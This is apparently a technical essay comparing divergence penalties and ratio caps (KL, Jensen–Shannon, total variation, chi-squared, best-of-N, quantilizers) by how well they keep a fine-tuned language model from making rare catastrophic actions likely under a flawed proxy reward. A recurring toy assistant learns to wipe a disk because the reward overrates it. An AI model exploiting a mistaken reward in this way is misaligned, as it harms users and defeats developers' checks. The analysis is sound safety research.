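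Machine-learning researchers call reverse KL *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a cluster of similar likely answers. The labels describe what happens when one fits a model to a fixed target that it cannot match exactly. Minimising reverse KL lets the model concentrate its probability on one peak, while minimising forward KL makes it spread some probability over all of them.

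The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are less reliable for penalties. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the reward, the base model and β together determine training's target distribution, and that a forward-KL penalty need not produce broad coverage. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative base probabilities under either penalty. With β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, forward KL guarantees that each answer keeps only about 0.1% of its base probability, so a weak penalty in either direction can leave nearly all the probability on one kind of answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts.

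### Symmetric measures with a maximum

Each direction misses something, so a symmetric measure looks like a natural compromise. *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* is the mean of the KL divergences of each policy from the average of the two. The squared *Hellinger distance* is 1 − Σ√(base(a)·trained(a)). Both stay finite even when the policies have no action in common, with JS at most ln 2 (about 0.69) and squared Hellinger at most 1.

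The table gives the penalty for raising the probability of a one-in-a-million action to three levels. The last column gives the action's rate under the best policy when its reward advantage is 0.5 and β is 0.1.

| Measure | To 10% | To 50% | To 100% | Rate under best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.8 | 0.015% |
| Forward KL | 0.11 | 0.69 | infinite | 80% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.69 | over 99.99% |
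| Squared Hellinger | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 99% |

With β = 0.1, the JS penalty never exceeds 0.07. A policy that always causes the catastrophe therefore scores better than the base policy once the catastrophe's reward advantage passes 0.07, whether the base probability was one in a million or zero. Under reverse KL, the threshold for the one-in-a-million action is 1.38. Raising the JS coefficient to 2 would give about the same threshold, but shifting a harmless choice from 50/50 to 90/10 would then incur a penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.04 under reverse KL.

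KL and JS are both *f-divergences*, which average a convex function f of t, the ratio of trained to base probability, under the base policy. For reverse KL, f(t) is t ln t, and for forward KL it is −ln t. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) lists the penalty each divergence gives per unit of probability placed on outputs that the reference distribution rules out. This penalty is infinite for reverse KL, zero for forward KL and ln 2 for JS (half that in the scaling used here). If the penalty is finite, a large enough reward can always outweigh it, even for an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

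Reverse KL is also finite for any action with a positive base probability, so a large enough reward outweighs it too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result for groups of similar solutions, which it calls strategies. Under a KL or JS penalty, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's reward lead divided by β passes a finite threshold. With reverse KL, unlike the other penalties, this threshold rises as the best strategy becomes rarer under the base policy.

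JS and Hellinger are weak because they have a maximum, not because they are symmetric. The sum of forward and reverse KL is also symmetric, but it is infinite if the policy ever takes an action to which the base model gives zero probability, or never takes one that the base model sometimes takes. For actions that are rare but possible under the base model, the sum still grows only logarithmically as they become rarer.

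### Mass-covering penalties in reasoning training

Researchers first explored these alternatives as ways to align models with human preferences. Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. Their divergences measured distance from a desired distribution, whereas the penalties discussed here measure distance from the base model. No divergence was best on every task, but JS often gave a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping outputs varied. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) used several divergences in direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reverse KL usually gave the best alignment but the least diverse outputs.

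Interest revived with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right. This training often improves a model's first answer but lowers its chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this loss to reverse KL and propose a method called DPH-RL. Before training, they sample several answers to each question from the base model. Questions that it nearly always answers correctly go into one set, each stored with a correct answer and that answer's log-probability. The rest go into an exploration set, which has no divergence penalty during training. Training applies a forward-KL or JS penalty to the first set, which makes the model rehearse what it already knew.

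They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using a dataset called Bird, then tested it on Bird, another query dataset, Spider, and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column is an average over six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
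| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No divergence penalty (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The clearest gain is in mathematics, where both versions of DPH-RL roughly kept the base model's score and reverse KL did worse than no penalty. On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL scored almost the same, and every trained model scored below the base model over 16 attempts. DPH-RL also changes which questions the penalty applies to, so the direction of the divergence may not explain all of the improvement.

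Later results are mixed. Huang and colleagues, citing DPH-RL, added a JS penalty to the training of two Qwen models. The penalty did better than plain GRPO in five of eight comparisons and worse in three, and it did not prevent the late collapse in accuracy that they were studying. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better than forward KL for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than the task needed. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did clearly better, but the penalty kept the model close to an adjusted copy of the current model rather than to a fixed base model.

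These experiments measured retained skills and the discovery of new solutions, not how often a model took a catastrophic action. DPH-RL's results are evidence that a mass-covering penalty can preserve useful behaviour, which could include warnings and refusals if developers put them in the rehearsal set. But DPH-RL applies no divergence penalty on its exploration set to restrain new behaviour. On the rehearsed questions, the forward-KL version's penalty would be only about 0.11 nats if the probability of a harmful response rose from zero to 10%.

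## Why L_p distances and total variation give little protection

Under an L_p distance, unlike reverse KL, a given rise in an action's probability costs the same however rare the action was. Write δ(a) for the trained policy's probability of an action minus the base policy's. Then

$$L_1=\sum_a|\delta(a)|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_a\delta(a)^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_a|\delta(a)|.$$

*Total variation distance* (TV) is half of L_1, and it is also the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event. The difference is largest for the event that the policy takes an action that training made more likely. The probability of this event rises by the sum of all the increases. Since each policy's probabilities add up to one, the total increase equals the total decrease, so each is half of L_1.

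Suppose training raises one action from one in a billion to 1%. In a separate case, it raises another action from 30% to 31%. If we treat everything else the policy might do as a single alternative, the distances are:

| Measure | 1 in a billion to 1% | 30% to 31% |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| L_2 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| L_∞ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.151 | 0.00024 |

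The L_p columns differ by one part in ten million, while the KL figures differ by a factor of about 640. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) points out that total variation is an f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|. When the probability ratio t is large, this f grows in proportion to t, while reverse KL's t ln t grows faster by a factor of ln t, which is why reverse KL gives more protection against rare actions.

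A total variation limit of c lets any action's probability rise by c, even if the base policy never takes the action. A small enough c would still keep catastrophes rare, so the limits should be compared by how much useful training they allow. Moving a harmless choice from 50% to 90% requires a total variation limit of 0.4, which also lets a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million reach 40%. A reverse-KL limit that allows the same harmless change holds the catastrophe below 4%. Holding it to one in 100,000 requires a total variation limit of 0.000009, which would let training move a harmless choice from 50% to only 50.0009%. The reverse-KL limit that holds the catastrophe to the same probability would allow 50.26%.

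L_2 and L_∞ are weaker still when they compare whole texts. Suppose the base model spreads its probability evenly over a million harmless texts, and the trained model spreads its own evenly over a million catastrophic ones. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they have no texts in common. But no single text's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so L_∞ is 0.000001 and L_2 is about 0.0014. A limit of 0.01 on the L_2 distance would therefore allow this change.

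### What an optimiser does with a total variation limit

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a stronger objection. It considers the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those within a total variation limit of the base policy. If this policy makes an action more likely than the base policy does, that action is optimal for the proxy reward. This holds even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted policy.

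The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice. Suppose the best policy within the distance limit raises the probability of action A above its base value, although action B has a higher proxy reward. Moving a tiny amount of probability from A to B brings A closer to its base value, which reduces the sum of the differences by the amount moved. Raising B adds at most the same amount back. The distance has therefore not grown, but the expected proxy reward has, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best within the limit.

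A similar exchange shows that the best policy takes probability from the lowest-scoring actions first, since that gains the most reward per unit of distance. It moves the whole allowance from the bottom of the ranking to the top and leaves the probabilities of the actions in between unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for agents that act over many steps, where an optimal action begins a course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The argument still holds if the distance covers everything from that step onwards. If the limit also covers earlier steps, a mediocre action at a late step can become more likely relative to its alternatives there because the policy has dropped a worse one.

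Suppose the disk-space assistant has four options. The proxy reward now favours compressing files over archiving them, and wiping the disk scores highest. The base policy's average score is 1.10. The table compares the best policy under a total variation limit of 0.05 with the best policy under a reverse KL penalty. The penalty uses β = 1.96 so that both policies have the same average score, 1.25.

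| Action | Score | Base | Total variation limit | Reverse KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | 70% | 70% | 64.0% |
| Compress | 2 | 20% | 20% | 30.5% |
| Ask | 0 | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Wipe the disk | 3 | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.00025% |

Both policies ask about half as often as before. Under the KL penalty, most of the gain comes from compressing more files, and wiping the disk becomes two and a half times as likely but stays very rare. Under the total variation limit, the assistant compresses files no more often than before, and it wipes the disk in one request out of 20.

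Under the total variation limit, the policy depends only on the order of the scores. If wiping the disk scored 2.01, barely more than compression, the policy would still wipe it 5% of the time. Under the KL penalty with the same β, the rate would be about 1.5 in a million. But because the total variation limit is a binding budget, it also keeps wiping at 5% if its score rises to 30, whereas under the KL penalty the rate would reach 71%.

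A fixed penalty on total variation has no such ceiling. Each unit of probability moved to the top-scoring action raises the expected score by the difference between the two actions' scores and raises the penalty by the coefficient, so the best policy moves either all of an action's probability or none of it. With a coefficient of 0.5, the assistant always wipes the disk. With 1.5, it never asks or archives, and it wipes the disk 80% of the time. Above 3, its policy stays the same as the base model's. The base probability of wiping the disk doesn't affect these thresholds.

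How much this matters depends on which action the proxy scores highest. If that action is harmless, a total variation limit only makes training improve the policy in an odd way. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-optimal behaviour under the proxy is what the designers want to prevent. That seems the right assumption for a safety measure, especially with language models, because the highest-scoring text among a vast number of possible texts is more likely than most to have got its score through a mistake in the reward model.

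### Pinsker's inequality and its missing converse

Pinsker's inequality, though too loose to be useful for rare events, does guarantee that a small KL divergence means a small total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base})}.$$

The proof splits the actions into those that training made more likely and the rest. The first group has probability p under the base policy and d under the trained policy, so TV is d − p. By the two-outcome bound, the KL is at least d ln(d/p) + (1−d) ln((1−d)/(1−p)). As a function of d, this expression and its slope are both zero at d = p, and its second derivative, 1/(d(1−d)), is at least 4, so the expression is at least 2(d−p)². Rearranging gives the inequality. Because total variation is symmetric, the same bound holds for forward KL.

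A total variation of 0.01 thus requires a KL of at least 0.0002 nats. Raising an action's probability from 30% to 31% takes slightly more, 0.00024 nats. Raising an action's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes about 750 times the minimum. If the base probability were zero, the KL would be infinite, but the total variation would still be 0.01.

The inequality therefore has no general converse. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily high. They prove limited converses that need extra information about the base policy. With a finite number of actions, the least likely of which has base probability q,

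$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) \;\le\; \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}^2}{q}\Big).$$

With a total variation of 0.01 and q at one in a billion, this bound allows a KL as high as 12.2 nats. The bound is useless for whole texts. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring string with a probability of about e^−1340 under Llama 2, so q can be no larger than that, and the bound is then above 1,300 nats.

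Another of their bounds replaces q with M, the largest factor by which training has raised any action's probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}\cdot\frac{M\ln M}{M-1}.$$

In the one-in-a-billion case, the probability ratio M is ten million, and the bound on the KL is 0.161 nats, close to the true value of 0.151. So a developer who knows the total variation can limit the KL fairly well by also limiting the probability ratio, which L_p distances don't measure.

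### When a total variation limit is enough

A total variation limit gives a simple guarantee about average harm. If an action's harm H lies between zero and some maximum, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[H]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[H] \;\le\; H_{\max}\cdot \mathrm{TV}.$$

At worst, training moves probability from harmless actions to the most harmful one. The total variation is the amount of probability moved, so the average harm rises by at most the total variation times the worst possible harm. For moderate harms, this bound is often good enough. If the worst an assistant can do is waste ten minutes of a user's time, a total variation of 0.05 adds at most 30 seconds of wasted time per request on average.

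This bound gives almost no protection against catastrophes. If the worst outcome is again the death of all eight billion people, a total variation of 0.01 allows the expected death toll to rise by 80 million, however improbable the outcome was under the base policy. To guarantee an increase of less than one expected death, the total variation would have to be below about one in eight billion.

Reinforcement learning researchers use guarantees of this kind to keep training stable. An algorithm usually estimates the benefit of a policy change using data from the current policy, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the current one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that the error in this estimate is at most a constant times the square of the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. They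 then replaced total variation with KL, using a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality. The penalty derived from their theory would have made training steps very small, so their practical algorithm limits the average KL per update instead.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the approach to safety costs. Their algorithm trains simulated robots while trying to keep an expected cost under a set limit. After an update with an average KL of at most κ, the cost can exceed the limit by no more than

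$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and ε is the largest expected extra cost in any state from letting the new policy choose one action. With κ = 0.01 nats and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. The formula depends on the cost's scale but has no term for how rare a costly event was before the update. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) build on the same combination of total variation and Pinsker's inequality.

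In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the bound to what they call catastrophic failures, such as a walking robot falling over. Their upper limit on the probability of failure contains the same term as the formula above. At the values just given, this limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless ε is below about 0.0007. If ε could be as large as 1, keeping the term to one in a million would require a KL of about 5 × 10⁻²¹ nats per update.

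In experiments, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. But it relies heavily on a second network that learns to predict failures and rejects risky actions before the robot takes them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the robot must fail a few times for this network to learn, which is acceptable when the failure is a simulated fall but not when it is a disaster that must never happen.

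All these methods also compare each new policy with the one just before it. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the starting policy is at most the sum of the distances between successive policies. After 100 updates of 0.01 each, that sum is 1, the maximum possible distance, and the policy may share no actions with the starting policy.

### Why language-model trainers like the cheap rare token

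Some researchers have recently adopted total variation for language models because it lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise freely. The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) stops encouraging a change to a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range around 1. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that this blocks a token from rising from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which moves hardly any probability, while it may allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Their alternative, DPPO, estimates the total variation or KL divergence between the new policy and the one that generated the data, and blocks further movement only when that divergence is too large.

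Their evidence on training stability is good. In one experiment, they stabilised an unstable method by blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poor answer. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. In another, removing PPO's limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning considerably faster. Reverse KL, like total variation, is much smaller for the rise to 10⁻³ in their example than for the fall to 0.80. If we again treat all other tokens as one alternative, the values are 0.0036 and 0.43 nats.

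In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace the block with a smooth penalty on the squared L_2 distance, weighted by how much better or worse than average the answer was. For a token in a good answer, the penalised objective is highest when the token's probability has risen by a fixed amount, regardless of its starting probability. They regard this as an advantage over chi-squared penalties, which divide each squared difference by the base probability and so penalise changes to rare tokens heavily.

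They may well be right about learning mathematics, where a rare token can start a better argument, but a rare token can also start a command that wipes a disk. Qi and colleagues prove a guarantee about average reward in which the permitted error is four times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the total variation summed over the answer's tokens. As with bounded harm, this guarantee is reassuring only when no single answer can do enormous damage. Neither method was designed to keep a model near a fixed base model, so a developer who wants that protection has to add it separately.

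### Distance between weights

A developer could also limit how far training moves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual measure is again the L_2 distance, here between the old and new weights. According to Achiam and colleagues, the standard policy-gradient update amounts to limiting this distance at each step.

Without further assumptions, a limit on how far the weights move does not bound the probability of any action, because a small change in a weight can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the log-odds of deleting files include a term equal to one weight times an input of 1,000. Raising that weight by 0.02 adds 20 to the log-odds, which takes the probability of deletion from one in a billion to about 33%. Large changes in weights can also have no effect. If each unit in a network outputs the larger of its input and zero, one can multiply a unit's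 incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's output.

Limiting weight distance would give more protection if the policy's sensitivity to its weights were also limited. If no action's log-probability could change by more than K per unit of weight distance, moving the weights by a distance r would multiply any action's probability by at most e^{Kr}. For rare actions, that would be a better guarantee than a KL budget if Kr were small. But any provable K for a large network would probably be too large to help.

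The same weights can produce different probabilities, because developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another, and the two do the arithmetic slightly differently. When Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same weights in both programs, the total variation between the two sets of token probabilities was fairly stable, but the probability ratios for rare tokens varied widely.

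## Chi-squared penalties and hard caps on the probability ratio

Reverse KL lets rare actions become common because it counts only the logarithm of the probability ratio. A measure that counts the ratio itself rises much faster. The best known is chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \sum_a \text{base}(a)\left(\frac{\text{trained}(a)}{\text{base}(a)}-1\right)^2.$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability, taken under the base policy. If training raises an action's probability from one in a million to 10%, the relative change is about 100,000 and its square is about ten billion. Even after weighting by one in a million, the action adds about 10,000 to the divergence. The same change has a reverse KL of only 1.06 nats. A developer can also set a hard cap M on the ratio of each action's trained probability to its base probability.

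Some papers define chi-squared with a factor of one half, and others leave it out. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) includes the half in its definition but not in its training penalty, so a coefficient of 0.1 on that penalty is as strong as 0.2 on a penalty with the half. Here, budgets use the formula above, and penalties include the half because it makes the best policy simpler to write.

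### How far a rare action can rise

Suppose again that catastrophic actions have total probability p under the base policy and d under the trained one. Grouping outcomes cannot increase chi-squared, so the divergence is at least the sum of a catastrophic term, (d−p)²/p, and a harmless term, (d−p)²/(1−p). These add up to (d−p)²/(p(1−p)), and solving for d gives

$$d \;\le\; p+\sqrt{\chi^2\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

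If a catastrophe has a small probability p under the base policy, the ceiling is roughly √(χ²p). Making p a thousand times smaller lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 32.

Rényi divergences, which Atar and colleagues used for rare events, connect KL to the hard cap. For an order α above 1,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a \text{base}(a)\left(\frac{\text{trained}(a)}{\text{base}(a)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

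The catastrophe's trained probability d is the base policy's average of the probability ratio, counting only catastrophic actions. Hölder's inequality bounds such an average by the α-th root of the average of ratio^α, multiplied by p^{(α−1)/α}. Substituting D_α gives

$$d \;\le\; \left(e^{D_\alpha}\,p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

At order 2, D_α equals ln(1 + χ²), and the bound is almost the same as the one for chi-squared. As α falls towards 1, D_α approaches KL and the exponent approaches zero, so the formula stops giving any protection and only the weaker two-outcome bound for KL remains. As α grows without limit, D_α approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, M, and the bound becomes

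$$d \;\le\; M\,p.$$

This last bound also has a one-line proof. If no single action becomes more than M times as likely, no group of actions does.

A fair comparison needs budgets that allow the same amount of useful training, so each budget in the table is just large enough to let a good action rise from 10% to 50%. The last three columns give the highest probability a catastrophic action could reach under that budget, depending on its base probability.

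| Measure | Budget | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Forward KL | 0.37 nats | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Reverse KL | 0.51 nats | 13% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 4.3% | 0.13% | 0.0042% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 1.38 nats | 1.6% | 0.0089% | 0.00005% |
| Ratio cap | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0.0000005% |

The exact figures depend on the useful change chosen, but the order of the measures stays the same if the good action starts at 1% instead of 10%. The ceilings for a one-in-a-million catastrophe are then 15% under reverse KL, 0.49% under chi-squared and 0.005% under a ratio cap, which now has to be 50.

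Chi-squared also limits average harm under a milder condition than KL does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[H]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[H] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\text{base}}(H)},$$

so the harm H needs only a finite variance under the base policy, whereas the KL bound needs large harms to become rarer at least exponentially fast. But a chi-squared budget still permits more expected harm from a rarer, more severe catastrophe. For the earlier pair of catastrophes, with harms of a million and a billion units, the budgets in the table let expected harm reach about 1,300 and 42,000 units under chi-squared, against 52,000 and 31 million under reverse KL. A ratio cap of 5 allows five units for each. Only the cap guarantees that expected harm grows by no more than a fixed factor, however the harm is distributed.

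### A fixed chi-squared penalty

With a fixed penalty, the change from KL to chi-squared turns an exponential into a straight line. By the same argument as for forward KL, r(a) − β·trained(a)/base(a) has the same value λ for every action that the best policy takes. Hence

$$\text{trained}(a)=\text{base}(a)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An action's ratio therefore grows only in proportion to its reward.

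Suppose a good action with a base probability of 10% scores 1, ordinary actions score 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million catastrophe a higher score than either. To compare the penalties fairly, we choose each β so that the good action would rise to 50% if there were no such mistake. That takes β = 0.455 for reverse KL and 0.225 for chi-squared. The best policy then causes the catastrophe at these rates:

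| Catastrophe's score | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.0014% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.0023% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.44% |

The mistaken score would have to reach about 225,000 before the best policy under the chi-squared penalty always caused the catastrophe. This tolerance of large errors is the strongest argument for using the penalty as a safety measure.

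The chi-squared penalty does less to preserve safe behaviour that the reward undervalues. In the earlier example of an assistant that sometimes warns before emptying a folder, reverse KL left one warning in 420,000 requests. With the same β of 0.1, the chi-squared formula gives a negative number for warnings, which the maximum turns into zero, so the assistant never warns.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

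Huang, Zhan and colleagues turned the penalty into a training method for language models by making a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes the formula for the best policy under reverse KL and solves it for the reward. If a policy is optimal, each answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the policy until these implied rewards predict which answer in each pair people preferred.

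Pure chi-squared does not allow this, because its best policy can give an answer zero probability and the answer's reward is then impossible to recover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a KL term to prevent zeros. The combined penalty is the average under the base policy of ½(z−1)² + z ln z, where z is the probability ratio. Its derivative is

$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z,$$

and this *link function* takes the place of DPO's ln z. The method, which they call χPO, also clips the implied differences in reward to a fixed range. Otherwise the training is the same.

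When the ratio is large, the z term dominates, so the ratio again grows at most in proportion to the reward. If rewards span a range R, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1 + R/β. This is because some answer must have a ratio of at most 1, and therefore a φ of at most 1. Any other answer's φ can be at most R/β higher, and z is no larger than φ(z) when z is above 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum factor is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty alone.

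The paper's main theorem concerns average quality. A reward model learned from the base model's answers is accurate on similar answers but may be badly wrong on others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, its average error under a new policy is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error under the base policy. Chi-squared therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be under the new policy, and penalising it amounts to assuming the worst where data are scarce, which researchers call *pessimism*. With n preference pairs, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for that other policy. So χPO should do about as well as any policy that the base model's answers cover well. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might have learned.

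An example from the paper, here with 1,000 preference pairs, shows the difference. Half the time, the base model gives a familiar answer worth 0.5. Two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. All other answers are worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward may confuse the two. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless unusual answer 96% of the time. With the same wrong reward and the same β, χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and the familiar answer more than 99% of the time. A larger β would protect DPO from this error but also stop it from learning to prefer the familiar answer reliably. The paper has a more elaborate example in which no β works for DPO.

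These guarantees require that the model can represent the best policy and that the implied rewards are bounded, and both conditions are hard to check for a large network. The constant in front of √(C/n) also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on C, which the developer does not know.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters, to summarise posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three runs.

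| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO clearly tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better. But at equal β its penalty is stronger by construction, since it adds chi-squared to the KL term that DPO already has, and the trained policies did stay closer to the base model. At each method's best setting the scores were 56.5 and 55.8, a difference within the noise. The experiment supports χPO as a safeguard against a badly chosen β more than as a way to better summaries, and it did not measure rare harmful outputs.

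### Selecting among sampled answers

A developer can also leave the base model's weights unchanged and use *best-of-N* sampling, in which the base model writes N answers and the one a reward model scores highest is chosen. This automatically caps the probability ratio at N, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. With N = 8,192, a catastrophic answer with a base probability of one in a million has at most about a 0.8% chance of being chosen, even if the reward model always scores it highest.

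Quality improves far more slowly than this cap rises as N increases. *From Curiosity to Caution (2026)* works out the best case, in which a perfect judge picks among N answers whose quality is normally distributed, and the expected gain is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Raising N from 10 to 1,000 increases the actual average gain from about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, while the cap on the probability of a rare catastrophe becomes 100 times higher.

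A larger N can also make ordinary answers worse, because it turns up more answers that an imperfect reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting loss can grow with the square root of N. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the chi-squared formula. It samples answers, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to (r − λ)/β, or never if that is negative. Once β is set, drawing more samples does not weaken the method's guarantee. The largest probability ratio is of order R/β, so the number of samples needed is also of that order, up to a logarithmic factor. Imitating the best KL-penalised policy in the same way can take about e^{R/β} samples.

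Huang, Block and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with the small model Phi-3-Mini on three sets of questions and four reward models, using 8,192 samples. It scored higher than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons. With the weakest reward model, on school mathematics, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With stronger reward models the gap was often small or reversed, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured the pessimistic method, because the team used its best β but a fixed, large N for best-of-N.

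Later papers disagree about how much pessimism is useful. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures success by how often an answer beats the base model's, and finds that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already optimal by that standard. It proposes another regularised version that does not get worse as N grows, but predicts that ordinary best-of-N will remain the usual choice where that property is not needed. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) seeks a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic selection, and notes that all such methods need a base model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

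### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent designed for cases where the reward might miss something important. It ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from them in the base policy's proportions. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top 10%. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero, except that an action on the boundary may be partly included.

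Let c(a) be any cost, never negative, that the proxy reward leaves out. Since no action's probability exceeds base(a)/q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]=\sum_a \text{quantilizer}(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\text{base}(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the base policy's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions cause it.

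Taylor also proved that no other policy earns more proxy reward with the same guarantee. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, the guarantee would fail for a cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action. A policy that meets the guarantee for every cost function must therefore obey a ratio cap of 1/q. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward under this cap because it raises the probability of the highest-reward action to its limit, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

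The disk-space assistant with four options wipes the disk once in a million requests. A 0.8-quantilizer built from it archives files 75% of the time, compresses them 25% of the time and wipes the disk 0.000125% of the time. Its average score is 1.25. The earlier policies had the same average score, but they wiped the disk 5% of the time under a total variation limit and 0.00025% of the time under a KL penalty.

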